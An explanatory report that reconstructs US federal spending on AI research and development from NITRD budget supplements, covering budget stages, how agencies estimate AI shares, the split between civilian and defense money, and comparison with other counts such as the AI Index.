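# US Federal Spending on AI Research and Development: Totals, Agencies and Comparisons

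## What the federal count of AI research spending includes

The United States government publishes a yearly count of the money its agencies put into artificial intelligence (AI) research and development (R&D). The count comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. It goes to Congress as a supplement to the President's budget. The latest edition is the *Supplement to the President’s FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across the executive branch. The supplement lists AI research at $3.9 billion for fiscal year (FY) 2024, $4.2 billion for FY2025 and $2.8 billion for FY2026. A federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.

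Those three amounts come from different stages of the budget process, so they don't form a spending series. The FY2024 amount is final budget authority, the legal permission agencies had to commit money. The FY2025 amount is an estimate based on what Congress enacted, and the FY2026 amount is what the President proposed. The one-third drop in FY2026 is therefore only a proposed cut to AI research.

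### The budget cycle

Each fiscal year has three figures for AI research funding. The first is the President's request. After Congress enacts appropriations, agencies work out how much of the money they received will go to AI research. Most NITRD supplements label this second figure "enacted", but the latest labels it "estimated". After the year closes, agencies report their final budget authority as the "actual" figure. Each supplement covers three consecutive years, one at each stage, so the same year appears in three editions with a different amount in each. FY2024 is the latest year with an actual figure.

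| FY2024 stage | Edition | Core AI ($ millions) | AI crosscut ($ millions) | Total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | FY2024 | 1,872.4 | 1,213.4 | 3,085.8 |
| Enacted | FY2025 | 1,789.0 | 1,188.5 | 2,977.5 |
| Enacted, with supplemental funds | FY2025 | 1,805.5 | 1,207.7 | 3,013.2 |
| Actual, with supplemental funds | FY2026 | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |

Core AI is money for programs whose main purpose is AI, and the AI crosscut is the AI share of other computing research. The request comes from NITRD's online tables, and the enacted figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President’s FY2025 Budget* (2024). Supplemental funds are money Congress provides outside the regular annual appropriations. For FY2024, $3.1 billion, $3.0 billion and $3.9 billion are all correct figures if the budget stage is stated.

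The actual figure is 30 percent above the enacted one. Congress mostly does not vote a specific sum for AI. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a budget hearing, explains that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, typically receives its discretionary money in six broad accounts. The "enacted" AI figure is therefore largely an agency's expectation of how it will divide an account, and the "actual" figure reflects what it went on to fund. For FY2024, NSF's core AI money went from $400.1 million enacted to $550.0 million actual. The National Science and Technology Council's general explanation is that, in high-priority areas, researchers submit and agencies fund more proposals than the request assumed. Supplemental funds explain little of the gap, since they make up only $78.3 million of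 the actual core figure. A change in how NIH estimates its AI share explains more, as the figures below show.

### How the count began

Congress created what is now NITRD in the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, after a decade of growing foreign competition in supercomputing. The supplement is the annual report to Congress that the Act calls for. Congress has since reauthorized and expanded the program three times, most recently in 2017. Agencies pay for the research out of their own budgets, and NITRD coordinates the work and adds up the amounts.

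For more than 25 years the report had no AI category. Agencies funded AI research but reported it under headings such as robotics or human-computer interaction. In February 2019, Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", required a standard way of accounting for AI research money. According to NITRD, the program responded by creating an AI category and also began to count the AI spending within other categories. The FY2020 budget request was the first to use the new method.

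Congress then required this reporting in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President’s FY2022 Budget* (2021) was the first edition to meet the requirement. It added a separate table for the National AI Research Institutes, a network of research partnerships that NSF leads and other agencies help to fund. The institutes received $69 million in enacted FY2024 funding. The table breaks down spending already included in the AI total, so adding it to that total would count the money twice. NSF, for example, reports its institute funding as part of core AI.

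### From a program to a total

The count starts when agencies assign each of their computing research programs to a subject category, which NITRD calls a program component area. The FY2026 supplement has 12 categories, including AI, cybersecurity, robotics, electronics, data management and computing infrastructure. Officials review the list every year. The AI category covers work that lets computers do what has traditionally required human intelligence: machine learning, computer vision, language processing, decision support and autonomous systems. It also includes new applications of these techniques, unless the work belongs mainly to another category.

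That last condition does a lot of the sorting, and the boundary can be fine. NITRD gives agencies examples:

- Core AI includes general methods for machine vision, research that is primarily machine learning, algorithms for computational linguistics, security problems unique to AI (such as ways to exploit flaws in a system's goals), and brain-inspired "neuromorphic" chips optimized for neural networks.
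- Other categories take research on robots, on the tools and systems for managing and analyzing data, on broad questions of human-machine interaction, on cybersecurity in general, and on general neuromorphic computing.

Two neuromorphic chip projects in neighboring laboratories can thus land in different categories, depending on whether the designers had neural networks in mind.

Agencies report all their spending in the AI category, then state how much of their spending in each other category supports AI. For example, they count the full cost of a robotics program in the robotics category and list its AI portion again in a separate table called the crosscut. The AI total is the sum of the AI category, or core AI, and the crosscut. Because the crosscut repeats money already reported in other categories, the AI total is part of the overall NITRD budget ($2.8 billion of $7.8 billion in the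 FY2026 request).

According to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020), agencies requested $912.0 million in the AI category for FY2021 and identified another $590.5 million of AI work in other categories. The largest parts of the second amount were $115.4 million in data management, $99.9 million in computing infrastructure and $83.8 million in human-computer interaction. The total of $1,502.5 million, given as "$1.5 billion" in the official summary, covers civilian agencies only. The AI column in the main budget table includes only the $912.0 million, which leaves out 39 percent of the total.

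In that request, NSF counted all of its $57.6 million for robotics as AI, but only about 40 percent of its data management money ($84.1 million of $212.9 million) and under 14 percent of its networking money ($17.7 million of $131.0 million).

The same request also has two official growth rates, 54.3 percent over the FY2020 request and 34.4 percent over the amount enacted for FY2020. Both are correct, but only the first compares one request with another. Rounding can also distort growth rates, so they are best checked against the unrounded amounts. The National Science and Technology Council reported a 6.5 percent rise from the FY2024 to the FY2025 AI request, which matches the rounded amounts of $3.1 billion and $3.3 billion. The unrounded amounts, $3,085.8 million and $3,316.1 million, give a rise of 7.5 percent.

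The crosscut is the less reliable part of the count because it depends on each agency's judgment of what fraction of a program is AI. This matters most at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, which accounts for $979.8 million of the $1,674.3 million crosscut in FY2024. Its largest entry is data management, where it classed $535.2 million out of $1,328.4 million as AI, or 40.3 percent. The fraction is also 40.3 percent for FY2025 and the FY2026 request, even though the category's total funding falls by almost two fifths between those two years. The fractions for NIH's other large categories also stay constant. NIH appears to multiply each category's funding by a fixed fraction rather than count AI projects one by one.

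NIH counted 6.7 percent of its data management funding as AI in the FY2021 edition and 30.5 percent in the FY2025 edition. As a result, between the enacted and actual figures for FY2024, NIH's data management funding grew by $17.8 million while the part counted as AI grew by $135.5 million. NIH may have good reason to use the higher fraction, since more biomedical data work now uses machine learning. But most of the AI increase comes from a new estimate of how much existing work counts as AI, and it accounts for about 15 percent of the gap between the enacted and actual totals for FY2024.

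### What falls outside

The NITRD count covers research and development, so it excludes purchases such as diagnostic software for a federal hospital or a chatbot for a tax office. Those purchases appear in contract data, as in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), an analysis of federal AI contracts by the think tank Brookings. The count does include some spending on equipment. Agencies report the cost of buying and running high-capability computers for research under computing infrastructure, and the AI share of that cost, $204.7 million in FY2024, is part of the count.

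Some research is missing too. Many agencies take part in NITRD's working groups without having a line in its budget tables. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the intelligence community, is the clearest case. The FY2021 supplement names two IARPA programs on the security of AI systems, so the agency plainly funds AI research, yet neither that edition nor the FY2026 one has a row for its money. The Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Census Bureau and the Patent and Trademark Office are also on the FY2026 list of participants and absent from the tables. A missing row says nothing about how much an agency spends. (Defense research raises further problems of disclosure, which need separate treatment.)

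Adding a large spending announcement to a NITRD total can count the same money twice. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science. The money is to come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. Some of those awards could well appear later in NITRD's tables.

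### The delay in publication

The supplements come out late, and the FY2026 edition was much later than the others. The President sent the FY2026 budget to Congress on 2 May 2025, but the supplement describing its AI research did not appear until May 2026, seven months into the fiscal year. The FY2021 edition took about six months, from February to August 2020. The FY2022, FY2023 and FY2025 editions all appeared in late November or early December, after the fiscal year they describe had begun.

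The FY2026 column was out of date by May 2026. Congress had enacted FY2026 appropriations, and the administration had published its FY2027 request in April. Figures from the House Science Committee imply that NSF received about $8.8 billion for FY2026, more than double the $4.0 billion in discretionary money requested for FY2027. The supplement's $516.7 million for AI research at NSF in FY2026, down from an estimated $890.1 million the year before, is the President's proposal and does not reflect the enacted appropriations. The National Science and Technology Council warns in a footnote that its FY2026 numbers may not match final spending. The actual figure for FY2025, which ended in September 2025, would appear in the FY2027 edition.

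### Why NITRD's AI figures compare only with each other

When the count was new, the National Science and Technology Council stated that its AI figures could be compared only with other AI figures from NITRD, and NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* repeats this. The reason given is that the FY2020 request introduced a new reporting process and a new definition of AI's scope. The figures therefore cannot be compared with the program's earlier reports, which had no AI category.

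Most outside counts also can't be compared with the NITRD total. Suppose an analyst adds up every federal grant whose description mentions machine learning. A robotics grant would count at its full value, while an agency reporting to NITRD might count a third of it. A data management program that never mentions AI would be left out, though NIH would class 40 percent of it as AI. The two totals could differ by hundreds of millions of dollars even if neither contained an error. NITRD's own figures are comparable only at the same budget stage, and only while the reporting agencies and their AI fractions stay roughly the same.

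## How to build a series by year and agency

Most fiscal years have several published AI figures, so a series needs a rule for choosing one and a note of what it covers. Five steps are enough:

1. For each year, take the latest supplement that covers it. Actual figures appear in the edition dated two years later, so the FY2022 actual is in the FY2024 edition.
2. Add core AI and the AI crosscut.
3. Write the budget stage next to the total.
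4. Treat supplemental funds the same way in every year. The FY2022 to FY2025 editions list them in separate rows, but the FY2026 edition folds them into the agency figures and doesn't show how much of the crosscut they make up. Since nobody can take them out of the newest figures, the consistent choice is to add them to the older ones.
5. Mark each year in which the agencies covered or the counting methods changed.

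An edition's tables are a more reliable guide to which years it covers than the notice announcing it. NITRD (2023) described the FY2024 supplement as covering FY2021 to FY2023, apparently in text carried over from the year before, but the totals NITRD gives from that supplement cover FY2022 to FY2024. NITRD also offers the agency budget figures as CSV files, which saves copying them from PDFs.

### The series from FY2020 to FY2026

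| Fiscal year and stage | Edition | Core AI | AI crosscut | Core plus crosscut | Separate supplemental funds | Total with supplemental funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2020 request, civilian | FY2020 | – | – | 973.5 | – | – |
| FY2020 enacted, civilian | FY2021 | – | – | about 1,118 | – | – |
| FY2021 request, civilian | FY2021 | 912.0 | 590.5 | 1,502.5 | – | – |
| FY2021 actual | FY2023 | 1,578.2 | 831.4 | 2,409.6 | 44.3 | 2,453.9 |
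| FY2022 actual | FY2024 | 1,838.6 | 1,075.5 | 2,914.1 | 23.1 | 2,937.2 |
| FY2023 actual | FY2025 | 1,914.2 | 1,207.7 | 3,121.9 | 84.7 | 3,206.6 |
| FY2024 actual | FY2026 | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 | in the total | 3,911.3 |
| FY2025 estimated | FY2026 | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 | in the total | 4,191.3 |
| FY2026 request | FY2026 | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 | none listed | 2,822.8 |

The official growth rate from the FY2020 enacted amount to $1,502.5 million was 34.4 percent, so the enacted amount was about $1,118 million. The National Science and Technology Council put actual FY2020 spending on core AI at $797.5 million, again for civilian agencies only.

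The largest break comes at the FY2021 actual, when the total begins to include defense agencies. Only the four rows from the FY2021 actual to the FY2024 actual have both the same budget stage and broad coverage. Over those four years, the total with supplemental funds rose 59 percent, though a good part of that increase came from changes in counting.

The FY2021 AI total probably leaves out about $15 million of research at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In the FY2023 edition, NITRD listed $14.8 million from VA under networking for FY2021, but it described the department's planned increase as AI money. The previous edition had placed VA's money under AI.

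The other case is $47.5 million in supplemental funds for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the National Science and Technology Council listed under FY2023 in the FY2025 edition and under FY2024 in the next one. That later edition also moved a smaller FDA supplement of $4.9 million from FY2024 to FY2025, so the Council probably changed how it dated the funds rather than recording a second round of money. Adding supplemental funds in every year, as in the last column, therefore counts the $47.5 million twice. Removing it from FY2024 would lower that year's total by about 1 percent, to $3,863.8 million.

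### The leading agencies

The table below sums core and crosscut funding for the largest agencies and those whose figures changed most. The FY2024 enacted column excludes $35.7 million in supplemental funds, but the later columns include them.

| Agency ($ millions) | FY2024 enacted | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 request | Proposed change, FY2025 to FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
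| NIH | 1,060.2 | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 | −41% |
| NSF | 602.6 | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 | −42% |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | 367.9 | 483.3 | 530.6 | 394.3 | −26% |
| Energy Department, without NNSA | 183.3 | 407.5 | 560.2 | 448.6 | −20% |
| DARPA | 346.6 | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 | −25% |
| ARPA-H | 50.6 | 135.6 | 158.2 | 50.1 | −68% |
| Agriculture Department | 138.1 | 108.8 | 111.1 | 99.3 | −11% |
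| NNSA | 28.0 | 60.0 | 85.5 | 82.3 | −4% |
| VA | 10.0 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 | +4% |
| All others | 190.2 | 251.8 | 217.8 | 190.5 | −13% |
| Total | 2,977.5 | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 | −33% |

DARPA is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and ARPA-H is its newer counterpart for health. NNSA, the National Nuclear Security Administration, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NITRD's tables list DARPA separately from the Defense Department and NNSA separately from the Energy Department, so ranking spending by department requires adding each agency's row to its department's.

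NIH and NSF account for 54 percent of the FY2024 total. NIH is the largest funder only if the count includes the crosscut, which makes up 77 percent of its AI money. In core AI, which covers programs whose main purpose is AI, NSF leads with $550.0 million and NIH comes fifth with $290.3 million, just behind the Energy Department.

### Why the FY2024 figure rose by almost a third

The FY2024 total grew by $933.8 million between the enacted and actual figures. Five agencies accounted for 83 percent of the net increase: the Energy Department excluding NNSA ($224.2 million), NSF ($222.3 million), NIH ($209.9 million), ARPA-H ($85.0 million) and VA ($37.0 million).

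The record fits the National Science and Technology Council's general explanation that actual spending in priority areas tends to exceed requests. Actual AI spending was 18 percent above the request for FY2023 and 27 percent above it for FY2024. It also exceeded the enacted figure each year, by 14 percent in FY2022, 6 percent in FY2023 and 31 percent in FY2024. Extra proposals can't explain all of the much larger FY2024 rise.

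One reason is that AI funding grew by more than funding for computing research as a whole. With supplemental funds included throughout, NITRD's entire FY2024 budget rose by $666.1 million between the two editions, while its AI part rose by $898.1 million. Even if the entire $666.1 million went to AI, the other $232.0 million must have come from money that agencies had previously reported as something else. Agencies may have moved that money into AI projects or started to count more of their existing work as AI.

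At NIH the evidence favors the second explanation. The fixed share that NIH seems to apply to each category changes from one edition to the next. For data management, the FY2025 edition has $406.4 million of $1,332.5 million for FY2023, $399.7 million of $1,310.6 million for FY2024 and $422.5 million of $1,385.1 million for FY2025. Each works out at 30.5 percent, against 40.3 percent in the next edition. The shares for NIH's other large categories changed too:

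| NIH category | AI share, FY2023 edition | AI share, FY2025 edition | AI share, FY2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | 17.8% | 30.5% | 40.3% |
| Human-computer interaction | 21.6% | 35.5% | 37.7% |
| Computing infrastructure | 13.1% | 20.4% | 24.3% |
| Software | 22.2% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Research on high-capability computers | 48.8% | 33.2% | 64.9% |

NIH reported a crosscut of $979.8 million for FY2024. If it had applied the shares from the FY2025 edition to the funding it reported for that year, the crosscut would have been about $793 million. The new shares therefore added about $186 million, a fifth of the whole federal revision, while NIH's core AI funding fell by $3.0 million.

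The effect is larger over a longer period. Using the FY2023-edition shares would cut NIH's FY2024 crosscut to about $491 million, and the $489 million difference equals a third of the growth in the federal total since FY2021. Attributing that third to reclassification is an inference, since NITRD doesn't explain the new shares and biomedical research has certainly come to use more AI. But a single percentage applied to three different years can't show when that use increased.

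NSF seems to estimate its crosscut in a similar way, but with rounder percentages. In the FY2026 edition, nearly all the shares it counts as AI are close to multiples of 10 percent, such as 30 percent of data management, 40 percent of human-computer interaction and 20 percent of networked physical systems. The previous edition used 21, 32 and 18 percent. By the same calculation as for NIH, the higher shares added about $60 million to NSF's FY2024 figure. But most of NSF's revision came from core AI, which rose by $149.9 million, including $30.8 million in supplemental funds. This increase is the part of the revision most likely to reflect new awards.

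The share of each category that NSF counts as AI can also change from year to year within an edition. Between FY2024 and FY2025, NSF raised the share for computing infrastructure from 10 to 20 percent, so the AI amount rose from $23.3 million to $41.3 million even though the category shrank. NSF's core AI funding was flat over the same period, and its non-AI categories fell in total. The $65.2 million increase in its AI figure for FY2025 therefore comes from counting higher shares of those categories as AI.

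The other three revisions are harder to explain. The Energy Department's core AI figure rose from $157.7 million to $291.6 million, and the department also added $38.1 million of cybersecurity research and $51.2 million of computing infrastructure to its crosscut. NITRD's FY2023 edition listed $41.0 million for infrastructure in FY2021, but the FY2025 edition listed none for FY2023 or FY2024, so some of the rise seems to come from a return to an older way of reporting.

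ARPA-H's whole computing budget rose from $50.6 million to $141.9 million, enough to cover its AI increase without any relabeling. VA's figure has been erratic for years. VA requested $42.0 million for FY2023 but reported actual spending of $11.0 million, then reported $47.0 million for FY2024 after an enacted figure of $10.0 million. A change in what VA counts is at least as plausible as a nearly fivefold rise in spending.

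### The proposed FY2026 cuts and later decisions

The FY2026 request would cut the AI total by $1,368.5 million, or 33 percent, from the FY2025 estimate. NIH and NSF account for 65 percent of that cut. Core AI would fall 22 percent and the crosscut 46 percent.

AI's share of NITRD's budget stays at 36 percent in the request, although the administration presented it as focused on AI priorities. All federal computing research would fall by a third, and AI would fall with it. NIH's 41 percent AI cut follows almost automatically from a 41 percent cut to its computing research, because the AI shares are fixed. NSF made more of a choice, cutting its computing research by 57 percent but its core AI by only 25 percent, which would raise AI from 45 to 62 percent of its NITRD money.

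The FY2026 cut looks larger if you compare an estimate with a request than if you compare two requests. The request was $2,647.3 million for FY2023, $3,085.8 million for FY2024, $3,316.1 million for FY2025 and $2,822.8 million for FY2026. The FY2026 request is 15 percent below the FY2025 request, or about 18 percent below if NIH's shares are held at their FY2025-edition level. Rounding distorts another official growth rate. NITRD announced a 19.2 percent increase for the FY2024 request, but the unrounded amounts give 16.6 percent.

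Congress did not follow the request for NSF and provided roughly $8.8 billion for FY2026. The FY2027 request is $4.0 billion. Both figures cover the whole agency, not only AI. NITRD's AI figures for the enacted FY2026 budget and the FY2027 request belong in the FY2027 supplement, and the table can't be reliably extended until it is published. Multiplying NSF's new budget by an old AI share would assume that the share had stayed the same, but these shares change considerably.

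The reconciliation act of July 2025, a tax and spending law separate from the annual appropriations, also gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and begin work on AI models for science and engineering. The National Science and Technology Council lists no supplemental funds for the Energy Department in FY2025, so this money can't be identified in the series. The Council does list $100 million in supplemental AI funds for the Defense Department that year. Those funds may have come from the same act, but the Council does not name the law that provided them.

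### The pledge to double civilian AI research

The National Science and Technology Council reported in its FY2021 supplement that the administration would double nondefense research funding for AI and quantum information science by FY2022. The AI target was $1,947.0 million, double the FY2020 request of $973.5 million.

The budget did not reach the target at either of the first two stages, the request and the enacted amount. The FY2022 request, from the next administration, was officially 11.2 percent above the previous request, or about $1,671 million. The enacted amount for civilian agencies was $1,728.2 million, according to NITRD, or $1,730.4 million with supplemental funds. That is 78 percent above the baseline but more than $200 million below the target.

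Actual civilian spending in FY2022 may have reached the target of doubling. The actual total for all agencies was $363.8 million higher than the enacted total. Civilian agencies would have needed 60 percent of that increase to reach the target, and they held 68 percent of the enacted total. But the crosscut with the largest increase in the revision, $127.3 million, was data management, where NIH's AI share rose from 17.8 to 30.5 percent between the FY2023 and FY2025 editions. If the civilian figure did double, some of the increase probably came from counting more existing research as AI.

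The choice of baseline also matters. Twice the amount enacted for FY2020 is about $2,236 million, and the civilian figure would still be more than $140 million below that even if the entire FY2022 revision were added to it.

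## How to separate civilian from defense spending

The first AI total, the $973.5 million request for FY2020, excluded the Defense Department (DOD) because defense agencies did not release details of their AI budgets, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019), a budget analysis service. For defense spending, the service cited a speech on 10 September 2019 in which Michael Kratsios, then the US Chief Technology Officer, said DOD's AI investments came to nearly $1 billion. That figure included DARPA, Project Maven (which applies AI to surveillance imagery), the Joint AI Center and other programs.

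Adding the two amounts gives about $2 billion, but they are defined differently. Maven and the Joint AI Center existed largely to put AI to military use, while NITRD counts only research and development. The earliest defense figure in NITRD's tables, for FY2021, is $655.9 million. Kratsios's estimate may still have been right for the programs he had in mind.

### How defense entered the count

The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) was the first to include defense money in its AI tables. NITRD's request for all computing research rose from $7.8 billion for FY2022 to $9.6 billion for FY2023. The Council attributed the $1.8 billion increase to DOD's new AI reporting, and added that DARPA had also begun to report electronics research. The document's opening letter to Congress, from White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar, instead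 presents the increase as a sign of the administration's commitment to safe machine learning and equity.

The Council's explanation fits the tables much better, but it overstates the role of AI. The FY2023 request includes $653.9 million for core AI at DOD and DARPA and a larger amount, $708.7 million, for DARPA's electronics research. Together, these two items account for about three quarters of the official 23.1 percent increase. When defense is included in both years, NITRD's budget rises 12 percent, from $8,575.3 million enacted for FY2022 to $9,615.7 million requested for FY2023.

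The FY2023 edition also gives totals including defense for FY2021 and FY2022, along with separate nondefense totals. It does not cover FY2020, so that year has only a civilian figure. The FY2021 request of $1,502.5 million covered only civilian spending. Actual civilian spending that year was $1,753.7 million, 17 percent above the request. Comparing the request with the actual total of $2,409.6 million gives a misleading difference of 60 percent, because that total includes defense.

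The Council reported that the FY2023 request for civilian agencies alone was 5.9 percent above the FY2022 request. That rate comes from rounded amounts, $1.8 billion and $1.7 billion. The unrounded increase was about 10 percent.

NITRD's web page on AI spending still describes the series as "nondefense", although the FY2025 request it lists, $3,316.1 million, includes DOD. A note on the same page names the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Force among the agencies in its chart. The civilian part of the request was $2,640.0 million, so treating the full amount as civilian overstates civilian research by 26 percent.

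### The split from FY2021 to FY2026

The FY2026 edition prints no nondefense total, so the reader has to work it out. Three amounts make up the defense side: DOD's core AI, DOD's crosscut and DARPA's core AI. For FY2024 these are $359.4 million, $123.9 million and $322.3 million, or $805.6 million in all. The rest of the $3,911.3 million is civilian. (The latest tables list DOD as DOW, for Department of War.)

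The table applies the same method to the other years and includes supplemental funds throughout. The last column counts National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spending as defense rather than civilian.

| Fiscal year and stage ($ millions) | DARPA | Rest of DOD | Defense total | Civilian total | Defense share | Defense share with NNSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2021 actual | 412.0 | 263.0 | 675.0 | 1,778.9 | 27.5% | 28.8% |
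| FY2022 enacted | 456.7 | 389.8 | 846.5 | 1,730.4 | 32.8% | 34.0% |
| FY2023 actual | 334.9 | 325.8 | 660.7 | 2,545.9 | 20.6% | 21.7% |
| FY2024 actual | 322.3 | 483.3 | 805.6 | 3,105.7 | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| FY2025 estimated | 323.9 | 530.6 | 854.5 | 3,336.8 | 20.4% | 22.4% |
| FY2026 request | 241.8 | 394.3 | 636.1 | 2,186.7 | 22.5% | 25.4% |

The budget stage affects the defense share as much as it affects the total. Defense made up 30 percent of the FY2023 request but 21 percent of that year's actual figure. For FY2024, the share fell from 24 percent of the enacted amount to 21 percent of the actual amount, because the civilian figure grew much faster than the defense figure between the two editions. The 32.8 percent share for FY2022 is based on enacted amounts, so it is a poor guide to what defense agencies finally spent that year.

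Defense's share of federal AI research funding rises in the FY2026 request only because the administration proposed a deeper cut to civilian research (34 percent) than to defense research (26 percent). DOD's $100 million in supplemental funds for FY2025 makes the defense cut look larger, and without those funds the proposed cut is 16 percent.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the main agency that could be classified as either civilian or defense. The National Science and Technology Council counted it as nondefense when it last printed a civilian total, but the federal budget's functional categories place its nuclear weapons work under national defense. Some of its AI work also clearly concerns security. The Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists a request from NNSA's nonproliferation office for an additional $30.0 million to build computing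 systems for testing leading AI models, for uses such as export control and insider threats.

Counting NNSA as defense rather than civilian used to make little difference. NNSA reported $30.8 million of AI research for FY2021 and $60.0 million for FY2024, which adds one or two percentage points to the defense share. Its $82.3 million in the FY2026 request adds three points, because the request would cut NNSA's funding very little and most other agencies' funding a lot. Either treatment is defensible if the figure is labeled with the one used.

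### Why the defense share fell

Between FY2021 and FY2024, actual spending on AI research rose 75 percent at civilian agencies and 19 percent in defense. Civilian agencies accounted for 91 percent of the total increase. A reader could easily conclude that the government had shifted its AI research away from the military.

The core figures don't support that. Defense agencies had 33 percent of core AI in FY2021 and 30 percent in FY2024, which is hardly a shift. The large change is in the crosscut, where their share fell from 18 percent to 7 percent. Agencies differ in how they estimate the crosscut, and some have changed their approach:

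- If NIH had kept its AI fractions from the FY2023 edition, the defense share for FY2024 would be about 23.5 percent, so its higher fractions explain roughly three of the seven points lost.
- The Navy counted $63.3 million of data management research as AI for FY2021. By the FY2025 edition it counted none, for any of the three years covered.
- DARPA has never reported a crosscut. It had $947.8 million of other computing research in FY2024, including $185.4 million for cybersecurity, and classed none of it as AI. The rest of DOD counted about 6 percent of its other computing research as AI, and the same rate at DARPA would add some $60 million.

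The defense rows also have gaps. The Army's entry is zero for FY2021 and $75.3 million for FY2022. It seems unlikely that the Army did no AI research in FY2021, and if it spent a similar sum that year, more than half of the apparent growth in defense research disappears. The Office of the Secretary of Defense listed $28.2 million of AI work in communications research for FY2025 and nothing for the previous two years. The Council attributed part of DOD's increase in communications research to an oversight in that office's reporting.

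I would therefore be wary of any trend in the defense figures smaller than about $100 million.

### DARPA's figures

*AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*, a trade summary by GovWin IQ, gives a far too low figure for DARPA's AI research funding, reporting that it "decreased to $44M". The supplement itself lists $456.7 million enacted for FY2022 and $412.4 million requested for FY2023, a decrease of $44.3 million. GovWin IQ evidently mistook the size of the cut for the remaining amount.

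DARPA's actual AI funding was 22 percent lower in FY2024 than in FY2021, and the FY2026 request would cut it by another quarter. The Council attributes the decline to programs ending. DARPA was winding down its AI Next campaign, which was due to finish in FY2024, and the FY2025 request fell by $32.8 million as DARPA completed five programs, including one on defending AI systems against deception and one on giving machines common sense.

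DARPA's total request for computing research under NITRD is 8 percent higher for FY2026 than the FY2025 estimate, because electronics research would rise from $730.8 million to $1,001.2 million. Some of the resulting chips may well run AI, but DARPA reports none of this electronics money as AI research.

Elsewhere in DOD, AI research grew by 84 percent between FY2021 and FY2024, to $483.3 million. Part of that is the Army's missing figure.

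### Why this is not the Pentagon's whole AI budget

The $805.6 million for FY2024 should be labeled as AI research that DOD reported to NITRD, because the department's total spending on AI is larger.

Most of DOD's research money is for developing weapons and other systems. Its research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) account covers basic research, prototypes, testing and upgrades to equipment already in service. DOD requested $129.8 billion for the account in FY2023 and $144.6 billion in FY2024, according to budget slides from NDIA (2023), a defense industry association. NITRD's FY2023 request includes $803.1 million for defense AI research, which equals 0.6 percent of that year's RDT&E request. NITRD's defense rows come mainly from DARPA and the military services' research organizations, so they could easily omit AI that a contractor builds into a new aircraft or missile.

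This also helps explain why DOD looks so small in the AI count. Federal Budget IQ cites a Congressional Research Service analysis that puts DOD's share of all federal research and development funding at 41 percent, about twice its share of AI research in NITRD's tables. The National Science Foundation has 4 percent of the wider total but 21 percent of the AI funding in NITRD's tables for FY2024.

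The missing AI spending is hard to find in DOD's own budget lists. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2024 President's Budget* (2023), the comptroller's list of RDT&E programs, sorts them by military service and defense agency, and a single program can combine AI with other research. One DARPA line, for information and communications technology, had a request of $333.0 million for FY2024. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* describes an AI project within that line alongside others on computer hardware and cybersecurity. Counting the whole line as AI would include the hardware and cybersecurity projects, while leaving it out would miss the AI project. The request also measures something different from the $346.6 million of enacted AI research that DARPA reported to NITRD for the same year, although the two amounts are close.

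NITRD's count also excludes procurement, such as buying finished drones with AI on board or licenses for commercial AI software. An office that mainly works to get AI into use can therefore have a large budget and a small NITRD figure. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took over the work of the Joint AI Center, takes part in NITRD, but the FY2026 edition does not list the office among the DOD organizations whose funding is counted. Any research money the office has could be in the row for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, though that row had only $22.1 million of AI research enacted for FY2024.

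Nobody outside the government can add up the spending on classified work. According to Federal Budget IQ, NITRD's report leaves out funding for classified programs. The National Security Agency participates in NITRD, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, had a seat on NITRD's subcommittee in 2022. Like IARPA, neither agency has its own row in the tables, so some of their unclassified research may also be missing.

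The civilian total omits little spending because of secrecy. The defense total is best read as a minimum for military AI research, and it can't be used to estimate what the Pentagon spends on AI.

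## How to compare federal figures with the AI Index and private investment

The AI Index is a widely read annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). For several years, including in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions, its main figure for federal AI spending came from NITRD budgets. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* instead counted federal awards. The *AI Index Report 2026* also counts awards, but by a different method.

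The three earlier editions included an outside count of awards next to the NITRD figure. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, supplied the count in 2022, and Govini, a company that analyzes federal spending, supplied it in 2023 and 2024.

| Edition | Main federal figure | Period | Label | What it measures | Outside count of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.53 billion | FY2021 | Nondefense AI R&D | Civilian core AI plus crosscut | $1.79 billion (2021, contracts) |
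| 2023 | $1.73 billion | FY2022 | Nondefense AI R&D | Civilian core AI plus crosscut | $3.28 billion (FY2022) |
| 2024 | $1.79 billion | FY2023 | NITRD budget for AI | Core AI only, with defense | $3.33 billion (FY2023) |
| 2025 | $5.2 billion in contracts, $19.7 billion in grants | 2013–23 | Public spending on AI | Awards that match AI terms | – |
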